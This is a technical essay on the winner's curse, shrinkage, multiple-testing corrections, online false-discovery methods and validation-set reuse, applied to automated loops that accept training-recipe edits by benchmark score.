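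### When the top score is still the right choice

In the basic model, each candidate's expected true gain is its measured gain shrunk toward the same mean by the same factor. This shrinkage doesn't change the candidates' order, so the one with the best score also has the highest expected true gain, even though the score is a poor estimate of that gain.

Corrections that set data aside can make the choice worse. Suppose two recipes truly differ by 0.001 and each has four runs with a σ of 0.001. Choosing by all four runs picks the worse recipe 8% of the time. Choosing by two runs and keeping the other two for an unbiased estimate picks the worse recipe 16% of the time, which doubles the expected regret. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing by the uncorrected scores always gave the lowest regret, except in exact ties, where the choice doesn't matter.

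All this assumes that the candidates are equally noisy and have the same prior, meaning that nothing known in advance makes one more promising than another. Suppose candidate A uses an aggressive learning rate that makes training erratic, with e = 0.002, and measures 0.0036 better. Candidate B has had four steadier runs, with e = 0.0005, and measures 0.0020 better. A's reliability is only 0.06, so its expected true gain is 0.0002. B's reliability is 0.5, so its expected true gain is 0.0010. B is the better choice, but a loop that ranks by score would keep A. This can easily happen, since Zanolini and Le found one recipe ten times as noisy as another on the same machine. In a large batch, most of the top scores will come from erratic candidates.

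The prior also differs between changes. Changing the seed from 42 to 137, for example, has a μ and s of zero, so its expected true gain is zero whatever its measured score. A larger change, such as a new optimizer, might have a lower μ than a small adjustment but a much larger s, in which case a high score for it deserves more trust.

### A threshold for accepting a change

Even the best candidate may not be worth accepting, because the incumbent is also an option. The agent should accept a change only if its expected true gain is above zero:

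μ + h² × (measured gain − μ) > 0

Solving for the measured gain gives −μ × (1/h² − 1) on the right-hand side. Since 1/h² equals 1 + e²/s², the threshold is:

τ = −μe²/s²

If the average candidate has no effect, τ is zero, and Karpathy's rule of keeping anything that scores better is correct in terms of expected gain. If the average candidate helps, as it may when the recipe is still crude, τ is negative, and a change can be worth keeping even if it scores slightly worse. But in a well-tuned recipe, most changes probably do harm. With μ = −0.0005 and the same s and e as before, τ is 0.0005 × 4 = 0.0020.

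In that case, keep-if-better accepts about a third of the candidates when it compares them one at a time with an incumbent whose score is exact. The accepted candidates measure 0.0007 better on average but are truly 0.00025 worse, so the logged scores improve steadily while the recipe deteriorates. With the threshold at 0.0020, the agent accepts only about 13 candidates in 1,000, and these have a very small true gain, averaging 0.00008.

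The winner of a larger batch also tends to have a better true effect. The best of 1,000 candidates now has a measured gain of about 0.0031 and a true gain of about 0.0002. The best of ten has a measured gain of 0.0012 but a true loss of 0.0002. With these numbers, a batch needs about 50 candidates for its winner to be an improvement on average.

The threshold is proportional to e², so averaging four runs of each candidate lowers it from 0.0020 to 0.0005. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level would set it at 1.64e, or 0.0016 for single runs, regardless of μ and s. The rule can also account for complexity: if an edit makes the code messier and is worth having only for a true gain of at least 0.0002, the threshold rises by 0.0002/h², or 0.0010.

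When the incumbent has had only one run, the threshold needs to be set relative to the average score of the batch, which with a thousand candidates is much steadier than a single run. The expected true gain is very close to μ plus h² times the candidate's lead over that average, and in the example a candidate has to beat the average by 0.0025. This works only if the agent has a good estimate of μ from another source, because it can't tell from the batch whether the candidates are all good or the incumbent's run was bad.

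The rule also doesn't account for how an accepted change affects later candidates. A change with no gain of its own might make a better one possible.

Accepted changes are still overstated after applying a threshold, because a candidate whose true gain is close to the threshold needs luck to pass. With τ at 0.0020, a change with a true gain of 0.0010 measures 0.0025 on average when it passes. A change with a true gain of 0.0030 usually passes without luck, and its average overstatement is only 0.0003. Online A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users, show the same pattern. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bias grows with the noise and the threshold and falls as the true effect gets larger.

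### Shrinking the scores

The formula for the expected true gain already corrects the overstatement. It requires values for μ, s and e, but no new runs of the candidates. An empirical-Bayes method estimates the distribution of true gains from the scores themselves. The average of the measured gains estimates μ, and their variance minus e² estimates s². The analyst then shrinks every score toward the mean by the factor h².

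The subtraction makes the result very sensitive to e. In the example, the measured gains have a variance of 1.25 (in millionths), and noise accounts for 1.00 of it. If e is estimated at 0.0009 instead of 0.0010, s² is 0.44 and the winner's corrected gain is 0.0013; at 0.0011, s² is 0.04 and the corrected gain is 0.0001. Estimating e to within 10% takes about 50 repeated runs of the incumbent. Karpathy's loop makes none, so its log alone isn't enough for this correction.

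With the right prior, the estimate needs no further adjustment for selection, because it already uses the scores that determine the winner. Statisticians call this Dawid's paradox, because it seems odd that selecting the most extreme result makes no difference. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains it by treating the options as draws from a common population, but finds that the answer depends to a disturbing degree on the prior. *Overcoming the winners curse*, a paper from Amazon on features launched after A/B tests, proves that the shrunken total is right on average if the true effects follow the assumed bell curve.

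When the true effects don't follow a bell curve, the stated uncertainty can be far off. Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage with a normal (bell-curve) prior on estimates of how much growing up in different American neighborhoods raises children's later incomes. In simulations based on 50 metropolitan areas, shrinkage reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Its intervals contained the true value in 1% to just over 80% of simulations, depending on the area, and tended to do worse where the bell curve fit less well.

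### Tweedie's formula

Another empirical-Bayes method avoids choosing a shape for the true gains. Let p(m) be the density of the measured gains, in effect a smoothed histogram of the scores in the log. If the noise follows a bell curve, then:

expected true gain = m + e² × (slope of log p at m)

This is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a correction for the largest of many estimates. It works because each bar on the right-hand side of the histogram is shorter than the one before. Many more candidates have true gains a little below m than a little above it, so a candidate that measures m is more likely to be a lucky one from below than an unlucky one from above. The correction is larger where the bars shorten more steeply.

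When the true gains follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage. In the example, the slope at 0.0036 is about −2,900, and multiplying it by e² gives a correction of −0.0029, as before. In the batch with a few important changes, the histogram flattens beyond about 0.004, so the formula correctly leaves the highest scores almost unchanged.

Geneticists use the formula when they scan the genome for variants linked to a disease. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* contrasts it with a method that corrects each variant without using the others. A genome scan covers a very large number of variants, but a log of 1,000 training runs has perhaps three or four scores near the winner's, so its histogram has the least data where the formula needs the slope. The analyst has to fit a smooth curve to the whole histogram, and the correction for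 the winner depends mostly on that curve. The formula also still needs a value for e.

### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues make no assumption about how the true gains are distributed. Because the winner must have scored higher than the runner-up, their conditional method treats the winning score as a draw from a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. It then finds the true gain that would make the observed score the median of this truncated curve. The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true gains are.

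The estimate depends heavily on how close the runner-up is. Suppose the winner's measured gain is 0.00362 and e is 0.001. If the runner-up is 0.00033 behind, a typical gap in the example, the corrected gain is about 0.0018. A gap of 0.00023 lowers the corrected gain to 0.0008, and a gap of 0.00010 lowers it to −0.0032. Even with the typical gap, the 95% interval runs from −0.0076 to 0.0053, which is too wide to be useful.

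The hybrid method, which they recommend for most purposes, gives a narrower interval and a less extreme estimate. It first builds an interval wide enough to cover all the candidates' true gains at once with 99.5% probability, then applies the conditional method within it. With the typical gap, the interval shrinks to between −0.0009 and 0.0053. With a gap of 0.00010, the estimate is −0.0008 instead of −0.0032. Ordinary shrinkage gives a much narrower range in the example, −0.0002 to 0.0016, but only because it relies on knowing μ and s.

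On the neighborhood data, the average predicted benefit of moving a poor family to a top-rated area was 12.25 percentile points of adult income before correction, 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional method. The average width of the intervals was 1.13 points before correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the conditional method.

In JOBSTART, the San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 while the other 12 sites showed little effect. San Jose was so far ahead that both correction methods moved its estimate by at most $3. The US Department of Labor later tried to copy the program at 12 new sites and measured an effect of −$1,135. The winner's curse, as estimated by these corrections, is too small to explain that drop, so Andrews and colleagues concluded that the new sites really differed from San Jose.

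These methods assume bell-shaped noise. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the hybrid method also needs the covariance of the errors, which describes how large they are and how they vary together. In a screening log, the incumbent's error affects all 1,000 measured gains, so treating the gains as independent will produce wrong intervals.

### Correcting the total

A lab may care less about one winner than about the combined gain from everything it accepted. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction for this case at Airbnb, where many experiments run at once and the company launches the ones that pass a test. For candidates that pass a threshold τ, the expected overstatement of the total is:

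Σ e × φ((τ − Δ)/e)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the sum covers every candidate tested, including the rejected ones. Candidates with true gains near the threshold contribute most, because whether they pass depends on luck.

The true gains are unknown, so the analyst has to use the measured gains in the formula, which then overcorrects badly in a large batch of mostly useless changes. In the batch with μ = −0.0005 and τ = 0.0020, the 13 or so accepted changes have a measured total of 0.030 and a true total of 0.001. With the true gains, the formula gives the correct overstatement of 0.029. With the measured gains, which are more spread out and so more often close to the threshold, it gives 0.066. The corrected total would then be −0.036, wrongly implying that the accepted changes did harm overall. When a reader asked the statistician Andrew Gelman about Airbnb's method,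 he replied in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection* that the right approach was a multilevel model, which treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and shrinks them accordingly.

### Which correction to use

The remaining methods reuse the candidates' runs in other ways. Sample splitting picks the winner with half the data and measures its gain with the other half. Cross-fitting does this twice, swapping the halves, and averages the two results. The bootstrap draws many artificial data sets from the real one, picks a winner in each, and subtracts the average overstatement of those winners' gains from the real winner's measured gain.

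Splitting is impossible when each candidate has had only one run. With two runs of each, it gives an unbiased estimate but picks a worse candidate. In the 1,000-candidate example, the winner chosen using both runs has a true gain of 0.0009, compared with 0.0007 for the winner chosen using one. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss of about a quarter in their JOBSTART simulations. With so many candidates, the two halves in cross-fitting will also nearly always pick different winners, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than any particular recipe.

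If the analyst knows e, a bootstrap can work with only one run per change. It treats the measured gains as the true gains, adds fresh noise and picks a winner, repeating this many times to estimate the overstatement. But noise has already spread the measured gains too far apart, so the simulated screenings have clearer winners than the real one did, and the correction is too small. In the example, it removes 0.0022 of the 0.0029 overstatement and leaves an estimate of 0.0015, twice the true gain.

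Berman and colleagues compared these methods, along with shrinkage and the hybrid method, in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, repeating each setup 20,000 times. No method was best in every case. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of a single observation, the uncorrected score was best, because the selection was nearly always right and corrections only added noise. For differences in between, cross-fitting and the bootstrap both did well on bias. Bootstrap versions that draw much smaller artificial samples exaggerate the noise, and in near-ties they pushed the estimate below the true value. In the 1,000-candidate example, the two best candidates differ by about 0.15 standard deviations of a single run, so a correction is clearly needed.

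The least biased estimate wasn't always the closest to the true gain. When Berman and colleagues scored the methods by mean squared error, which counts scatter as well as bias, shrinkage often beat cross-fitting. An unbiased estimate that scatters widely may also leave a team unable to tell whether a change is worth adopting.

They then matched the simulation to data from Optimizely, an A/B-testing company, where 82% of the treatments had no effect, as one might expect of edits to a tuned recipe. With few treatments, cross-fitting again had the least bias and shrinkage the lowest mean squared error. By ten treatments, shrinkage and the bootstrap matched cross-fitting on bias, and the bootstrap had a lower mean squared error than shrinkage. The hybrid method's intervals had close to the right coverage. The simulations stop at ten treatments. Shrinkage would work much better on a log of 1,000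 candidates, because s would be estimated from 1,000 scores instead of ten.

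## How many accepted changes are false, and what multiple-testing corrections do

Shrinkage gives a better estimate of how much a change helps, but a lab that accepts hundreds of changes also needs to know how many of them do nothing. That number depends on how strict the test is, how likely it is to detect a real gain, and the base rate, which is the share of candidate changes that truly help.

### Base rates

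Suppose an agent tests 10,000 candidates against one incumbent whose average score it knows almost exactly. Of these candidates, 200 (2%) each improve the average score by 1.645 standard errors of a single comparison, and the other 9,800 have no effect. Agents already work on this scale. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs that two coding agents made in two weeks on the speedrun's optimizer track, where the aim is to reach a target loss in the fewest updates. The best recipe needed 2,930 updates, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

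The agent accepts a change if a useless one would score that well at most 5% of the time. The threshold for this one-sided test is 1.645 standard errors, the same size as a real change's true effect, so a real change passes when its noise is favorable, which is half the time. The agent therefore accepts 100 of the 200 real changes and 5% of the 9,800 useless ones, or 490. Of the 590 accepted changes, 83% are false.

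People often read a 5% test as a promise that 5% of the accepted changes are false. But the 5% is a share of the useless changes, and the 83% is a share of the accepted ones. With π for the base rate, α for the level of the test and power for the chance that a real change passes, the two are related by:

false share = (1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + π × power)

If 20% of the candidates helped, the same test would accept 1,000 real changes and 400 useless ones, so 29% of the accepted changes would be false. A test that works well on a crude recipe can therefore fail on a well-tuned one, where good ideas are rarer.

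The table gives the expected numbers for the 2% case with different thresholds and numbers of runs.

| Runs per candidate | Rule | Real changes accepted | Useless changes accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any better score | 190 | 4,900 | 96% |
| 1 | 5% test | 100 | 490 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.1% test | 15 | 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.0005% test | 0.56 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 4 | 5% test | 190 | 490 | 72% |
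| 4 | 0.1% test | 116 | 10 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.0005% test | 26 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

A stricter test with single runs removes nearly all the false changes, but also most of the real ones. At the Bonferroni level of 0.0005%, which is 5% divided by 10,000, the agent finds about half a real change on average. Running each candidate four times halves the standard error, so the same true gain is now 3.29 standard errors. At the 0.1% level, the agent then keeps 116 real changes instead of 15, while the number of false ones stays at ten.

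More runs don't help much if the threshold stays loose. At the 5% level, 490 useless changes pass however many runs each candidate gets, because the threshold sets the false positive rate. Replication is valuable because it makes it possible to use a strict threshold without missing too many real improvements.

Running each candidate four times also takes 40,000 runs instead of 10,000. With only 10,000 runs, the agent could test 2,500 candidates four times each. At the 0.1% level it would accept about 29 real changes and two or three useless ones, which is still twice as many real changes as it would accept by testing all 10,000 candidates once. Four or five runs per candidate is the best even split in this example. An agent can do better by repeating runs only for candidates that passed a first screening.

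### How often real checks accept useless changes

The first row of the table is for an incumbent whose score is assumed to be exact. Karpathy's loop instead compares each edit with the incumbent's single stored score, which greatly changes the result. Zanolini and Le calculate the chance that an edit is accepted when none of the edits has any effect. The first edit beats the stored score half the time. After r such edits, the next one is accepted only if its run is the best of all r + 2 runs, including the original incumbent's, so its chance is 1/(r + 2).

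These chances add up to about six acceptances for 700 useless edits and about nine for 10,000. Karpathy's agent kept roughly 20 of its 700 edits, far more than luck alone would produce. A loop with a stored score accepts few useless changes, but only because of lock-in, which also blocks small real gains. Each real improvement partly resets the process, because it needs less luck to be accepted, and useless edits then pass more easily for a while.

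The most direct way to measure a false-acceptance rate is to run unchanged code many times. Mengye Ren did this in *Outerloop* (November 2026), with 693 runs on a benchmark modeled on the speedrun. According to Zanolini and Le's account of the result, a check with one seed and an acceptance floor of 64 optimizer updates would accept about one useless change in seven. At that rate, it would accept about 1,400 of the 9,800 useless changes above.

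If the noise is normally distributed, a rate of one in seven puts the 64-update floor at only about 1.07 standard errors. Running three seeds per recipe would lower the rate to about 3%. Reaching 5% with one seed would require raising the floor to about 99 updates, which would also exclude many real gains.

Zanolini and Le simulated the cost of stricter checks for a contest that pays for each accepted improvement. Of their 200 candidate changes, 60% were useless and the rest had true gains of 20, 60 or 150 thousandths of a bit per byte. They set the noise of a run at 38 thousandths, the value they measured across recipes on the Mac mini. With one run of each recipe and no required margin, 36.6% of the money went to useless changes. About half of the accepted changes were useless, even though a generous 40% of the candidates were real improvements.

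They then tried 192 designs with different numbers of runs, margins and votes. No design met all three of these conditions: keeping the useless changes' share of the money below 5%, accepting 80% of the changes worth 60 thousandths, and using less than a machine-hour per candidate. Of the designs that met the first two, the one that used the least machine time took 24 runs, or two hours, per candidate. When they reduced the noise to 12 thousandths, 16 designs met all three. A lab that can reduce the noise in its training runs may gain more from that than from any statistical correction.

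### Bonferroni and Holm

Corrections for multiple testing start from each candidate's p-value, the probability that a useless change would score at least as well as the candidate did. If an agent tests ten useless changes independently and accepts every change with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it has a 40% chance of accepting at least one. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false acceptance the familywise error rate.

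The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten candidates and a target of 5%, a change needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to be accepted. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the chance of accepting any change falsely is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, no matter how the tests depend on each other.

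Sture Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and sometimes accepts more changes. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10. If it passes, the limit rises to 0.05/9 for the second, 0.05/8 for the third, and so on until one fails. The analyst rejects that candidate and all those after it. The limit can rise because, if the first acceptance was correct, at most nine useless changes remain.

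The table applies Holm's limits to ten invented p-values. The last column has the limits for another procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg.

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
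| 7 | 0.1300 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.3400 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.5800 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8600 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six changes pass. Bonferroni accepts only the first, because the second p-value, 0.0052, is just above the threshold of 0.005. Holm accepts the first two and stops at the third.

With 10,000 candidates, Holm's second limit is 0.05/9,999, so it is barely less strict than Bonferroni unless a large share of the candidates are real improvements. Such strict control makes sense when a single mistake is expensive, such as when a lab is choosing one change for a training run that will cost millions of dollars, but it rejects too many real improvements when the goal is a list of small edits.

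### Benjamini–Hochberg

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient target in 1995, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that do not help. Their procedure allows some false acceptances but limits this rate.

The analyst chooses a target q, here 5%, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The p-value at rank k has a limit of k × q/m, where m is the number of candidates. The analyst then finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts that candidate and every one ranked before it. In the table, this is rank 5, where the p-value of 0.024 is below the limit of 0.025. The procedure therefore accepts the first five changes, including the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own limit of 0.020.

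These limits come from estimating what share of the accepted changes are false. If all ten changes were useless, a cutoff of 0.025 would let through 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 of them on average. Five changes passed, so the estimated false share is 0.25 / 5 = 5%. The procedure uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate within the target. A batch with many real changes has many small p-values, so it gets a looser cutoff than a batch with few.

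The guarantee applies to the average false share over many batches, so a 5% target doesn't rule out a much higher share in one batch. If one of five accepted changes is false, the share is 20%.

In the 10,000-candidate example with single runs, the procedure at q = 10% accepts about one change. This is hardly better than Bonferroni, because single runs can't separate the real changes from the luckiest of the 9,800 useless ones. With four runs each, the cutoff is about 0.00135 and the procedure accepts about 136 changes, 123 of them real. The agent can find this cutoff without knowing the base rate, but it needs correct p-values, which require a good estimate of the noise.

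### Candidates that share an incumbent

The examples so far treat the tests as independent. If the agent compares every candidate with the same single run of the incumbent, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5.

Suppose the agent allows for the extra noise and sets its 5% threshold at 1.645 × √2, or 2.33, standard deviations of a single run. Over many batches, it still accepts 490 useless changes on average. In a particular batch, the number depends mostly on one run:

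| Incumbent's run, compared with its true average | Useless changes accepted |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation too good | 4 |
| Exactly right | 98 |
| One standard deviation too bad | about 900 |
| Two standard deviations too bad | about 3,600 |

Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence between tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and also for the positive dependence that a shared incumbent creates when the noise is bell-shaped. If the dependence could take any form, the analyst can divide the target q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. For 10,000 candidates, this sum is about 9.8, so a 10% target becomes roughly 1%.

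None of these guarantees makes a single batch reliable. Rerunning the incumbent is the better remedy, because a hundred extra runs add only 1% to the batch's compute and remove nearly all the shared error.

The same luck can also affect several candidates. An agent might try learning rates of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 with the same seed and see all three pass. If a favorable start helped all of them, the three acceptances are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

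### Tests with no fixed end

Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg need the whole batch of p-values before they can accept any change. A loop has to decide on each change before it proposes the next, and the number of remaining changes may be unknown. The simplest solution is to divide a fixed total significance level across an endless series of tests, for example with levels of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, which add up to 0.05. This controls the familywise error rate, but the level falls below one in ten million by the twentieth test.

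Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, lets a loop regain some of its testing budget when a change passes. The budget, often called alpha-wealth, starts at, say, 0.05. When the loop tests a change at level α, the budget falls by α/(1 − α) if the change fails and rises by up to 0.05 if it passes, which the loop can use for later tests. The method controls the expected number of false acceptances divided by the sum of the expected number of all acceptances and a small constant. This ratio is closely related to the false discovery rate.

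Whether the budget lasts depends on the base rate of real changes and the power of the tests. Suppose each test uses a level of 0.0005 and 2% of the changes are real. With four runs per candidate, a real change passes half the time, so the loop finds one in about every 100 tests. Those tests use up 0.05 of the budget and the discovery adds 0.05 back, so the loop can continue indefinitely. Over 10,000 tests it would accept about 100 real changes and five useless ones.

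With single runs, a real change passes only 5% of the time at that level, and the loop uses 0.50 of its budget for every 0.05 it gains, so it soon has to test at levels so low that almost nothing passes. Replication therefore matters even more in a stream than in a batch, because each missed improvement also leaves less budget for finding the next.

LORD, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, sets each test's significance level by a schedule instead of letting the agent choose it. The level jumps after each acceptance, on the assumption that enough of the error budget remains for more lenient tests, and then declines until the next acceptance. After a long run without acceptances, the level is tiny, so a real improvement tested then will probably fail.

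SAFFRON, by Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues, tries to avoid using up the error budget on tests of real changes. It deducts from the budget only when a p-value is above a set value such as 0.5, and then it deducts twice as much as LORD would. A useless change has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, so on average it uses as much of the budget as under LORD. A real change seldom has such a high p-value, so it uses very little. This saves a lot when many of the candidates are real, but only about 2% of the budget at a base rate of 2%.

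All three methods require each p-value to be valid given everything that happened before. Using a stored incumbent score violates this condition, so the agent should rerun the incumbent after each acceptance. Reusing the selection set to design new candidates also violates it, even with fresh seeds.

### Betting on each comparison

The loop may also stop testing a candidate as soon as the evidence seems clear, but with an ordinary test this raises the false positive rate. If a researcher checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant one, a two-sided 5% test finds a difference that doesn't exist about 19% of the time. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter when the researcher stops.

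*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies such a test to agents that revise their own instructions. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions, and the test ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1. On each remaining question, it bets half of the current stake that the candidate answered correctly, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The agent accepts the change once the stake reaches 20.

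If the candidate is no better, a win is at most as likely as a loss. Since the average of the multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, the expected stake never rises above 1. At most one useless candidate in 20 can therefore ever reach a stake of 20, because otherwise the average stake would exceed 1. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% even if the agent checks after every question.

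Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring the stake to 1.5 to the eighth power, or 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins, because nine bring the stake to only 19.2.

ZayxShawn tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on school math problems. Another model proposed one edit per round. The decision to keep it was based on 40 reused problems, and 120 fresh problems were used only to check the decisions. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it was a large real improvement. Keep-if-better accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them failed the check on fresh problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model it used 18% fewer evaluations.

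In a second experiment, the models' answers were somewhat random and no large improvement was available. Keep-if-better accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed the check. PACE accepted fewer than one per run. The check probably overstates the share of false edits somewhat, because 120 problems are too few to detect a gain of a point or two, and a small real gain may show up as zero or negative.

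A paired test with a fixed number of questions also accepted only the real improvement in the first experiment and less than one edit per run in the second, so the result didn't depend on betting. In a further comparison, an online false-discovery-rate rule was too strict, and at a level of 0.01 it missed the real improvement entirely. ZayxShawn concluded that correcting across rounds was unnecessary.

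That conclusion may not hold for a much longer loop. PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate separately, so with 9,800 useless candidates it allows up to 490 false acceptances. In practice it would often accept fewer. If the two versions disagree on only ten questions, a useless change can pass only by winning the first eight, which has a 1 in 256 chance. But with more questions the rate moves closer to the limit, so a loop that tests thousands of candidates should require a stake well above 20.

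The fixed bet also makes small gains hard to detect. A win does not make up for a loss, so the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins at least 63% of the disagreements. A change that wins 60% will usually fail even with unlimited data. With bets of a fifth of the stake, the same change would typically pass after about 150 disagreements. When the true gain in the first experiment was a moderate 18 points, PACE kept 14 of them on average, while keep-if-better kept all 18 along with some harmful edits. ZayxShawn accepts that the method is a poor choice where real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than wrongly accepting a change.

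To compare training recipes, each bet has to be on a pair of training runs. Betting on every passage of text with one trained model from each recipe would soon show which model is better, but seed 137 would pass that test because it did produce a better model. If each bet instead uses a new seed for both recipes, a change that truly gains one standard deviation of seed noise wins 76% of the pairs. It would typically pass after about 21 pairs, or 42 runs. A fixed design needs 32 runs for an 80% chance of catching the same gain, so being able to stop at any time requires more runs.

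### The speedrun's significance rule

The NanoGPT speedrun requires more evidence than Karpathy's loop does. Its rules, kept in the project's code repository by Keller Jordan and other contributors, require a new record to reach an average validation loss of 3.28 or less. Because runs vary, entrants must supply enough run logs to show this at p < 0.01. The record must also beat the previous time on the same hardware. As in Parameter Golf, pure speed optimizations are exempt from the significance test.

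With the standard deviation of 0.00145 that djdumpling measured, ten runs have to average about 0.0013 below the limit. Four runs would have to average about 0.0033 below it, partly because four runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. An entrant can therefore reach the required certainty either by doing more runs or by using a slightly longer training schedule to lower the loss.

Timing needs less care. Zanolini and Le put the median improvement between records at 1.2%. On an 80-second run, that is about one second, or ten times the variation between repeated timings on one machine.

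The test shows that the whole recipe reaches the target, but not that the newest change helped. If the old record's loss was below the target, an entrant could add a useless edit, cut a few updates and still pass. The edit would then get credit for time saved by cutting updates. To show whether the edit helped, the entrant would have to train the recipe with and without it for the same number of updates. Parameter Golf avoids part of this problem by requiring a margin over the previous record's loss.

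The rule also doesn't correct for failed attempts. Someone who tries 70 recipes that all just miss the target has about an even chance of having at least one pass at the 1% level. Zanolini and Le point out that entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post.

### False positives that do no harm

In the 10,000-candidate example with single runs, a developer who cares only about the final loss should choose the 5% test over the 0.1% test, even though it accepts 490 useless edits. Those edits leave the loss unchanged, while the stricter test rejects more real improvements. If the gains add up, the total true gain is about 165 standard errors with the 5% test and only 24 with the 0.1% test.

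Those edits still clutter the code. Compared with the 0.1% test, the 5% test adds about 565 edits for an extra 140 standard errors of gain, an average of 0.25 per edit. If that gain doesn't justify the work of maintaining an edit, the stricter test is better. With four runs per candidate, the 0.1% test yields 191 standard errors of gain from 126 edits, so a developer with enough computing time can get both a low loss and clean code.

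Accepting useless changes also wastes follow-up runs: if the agent tries ten variations on each change that passed the 5% test, 4,900 of the 5,900 runs go to variations on useless changes. The waste is greater if the lab promotes accepted changes to larger models, where each run may take days.

The example also leaves out harmful changes. Suppose half of the 9,800 changes each make performance worse by half a standard error. With single runs, keep-if-better against an exactly known incumbent would accept about 1,500 of them. Their combined harm would be about 756 standard errors, more than twice the 313 gained from the real changes. The 5% test would accept about 78, with a combined harm of 39 standard errors against a gain of 165.

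In ZayxShawn's second experiment, the largest model accepted about 13 edits per run under keep-if-better, all of them false according to the check, and its accuracy didn't change. The smallest model accepted about 21 and lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

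## What happens when the same validation set is used again and again

Corrections for multiple testing assume that earlier scores on the same data played no part in designing the later candidates. An automated loop breaks this assumption at every step. Suppose the selection set happens to contain a little more computer code than the source it came from. An edit that helps with code then scores slightly better than it would on the full source, and the loop keeps it. The agent sees in the log that this kind of edit worked and proposes more like it. Each kept edit carries information about that particular sample into the recipe and the agent's next idea, so the scores gradually become a worse guide to performance on fresh text, even though the selection set hasn't changed.

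### Fixed and adaptive candidates

Suppose an engineer chooses K models before seeing any scores and tests them all on n items, marking each answer right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Adding up the risk over all K models gives:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2K × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40K)/(2n)). On 10,000 items, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The error grows only like √(log K / n), so a large test set can be reused for many models.

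If each candidate depends on earlier scores, the bound has to cover every model the agent might have tried, not just the K it tried. Even if the agent learns only whether the loop kept or reverted each edit, 1,000 edits have 2^1,000 possible histories, and each history could lead to a different model. Replacing K with 2^K changes the bound's ln K term to about 0.7K, so the error can grow like √(K / n). With 1,000 edits and 10,000 items, the bound rises from 2.3 to 19 points.

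### Beating chance on coin-flip labels

This bound is a worst case, but a simple procedure produces errors that grow at the same rate. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call it the boosting attack:

1. Flip a coin to set each of 4,000 hidden labels, so that no classifier can truly do better than 50%.
2. Submit K classifiers that also answer at random, and note their scores.
3. Discard those that score below 50%.
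4. Let the remaining classifiers vote on each label, and submit the majority's answers.

The scores of random classifiers have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the ones that remain have an average score of 50.6%. Each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given label. A majority vote adds up these small advantages, while most of the randomness cancels out. If 500 of 1,000 classifiers remain, a label gets about 253 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of 11, and the majority is right 61% of the time.

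| Random classifiers | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% | 50% |

When the best single classifier is picked, its excess over 50% grows only as √(log K / n). The vote's excess starts out at about 0.23 × √(K / n), even though only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

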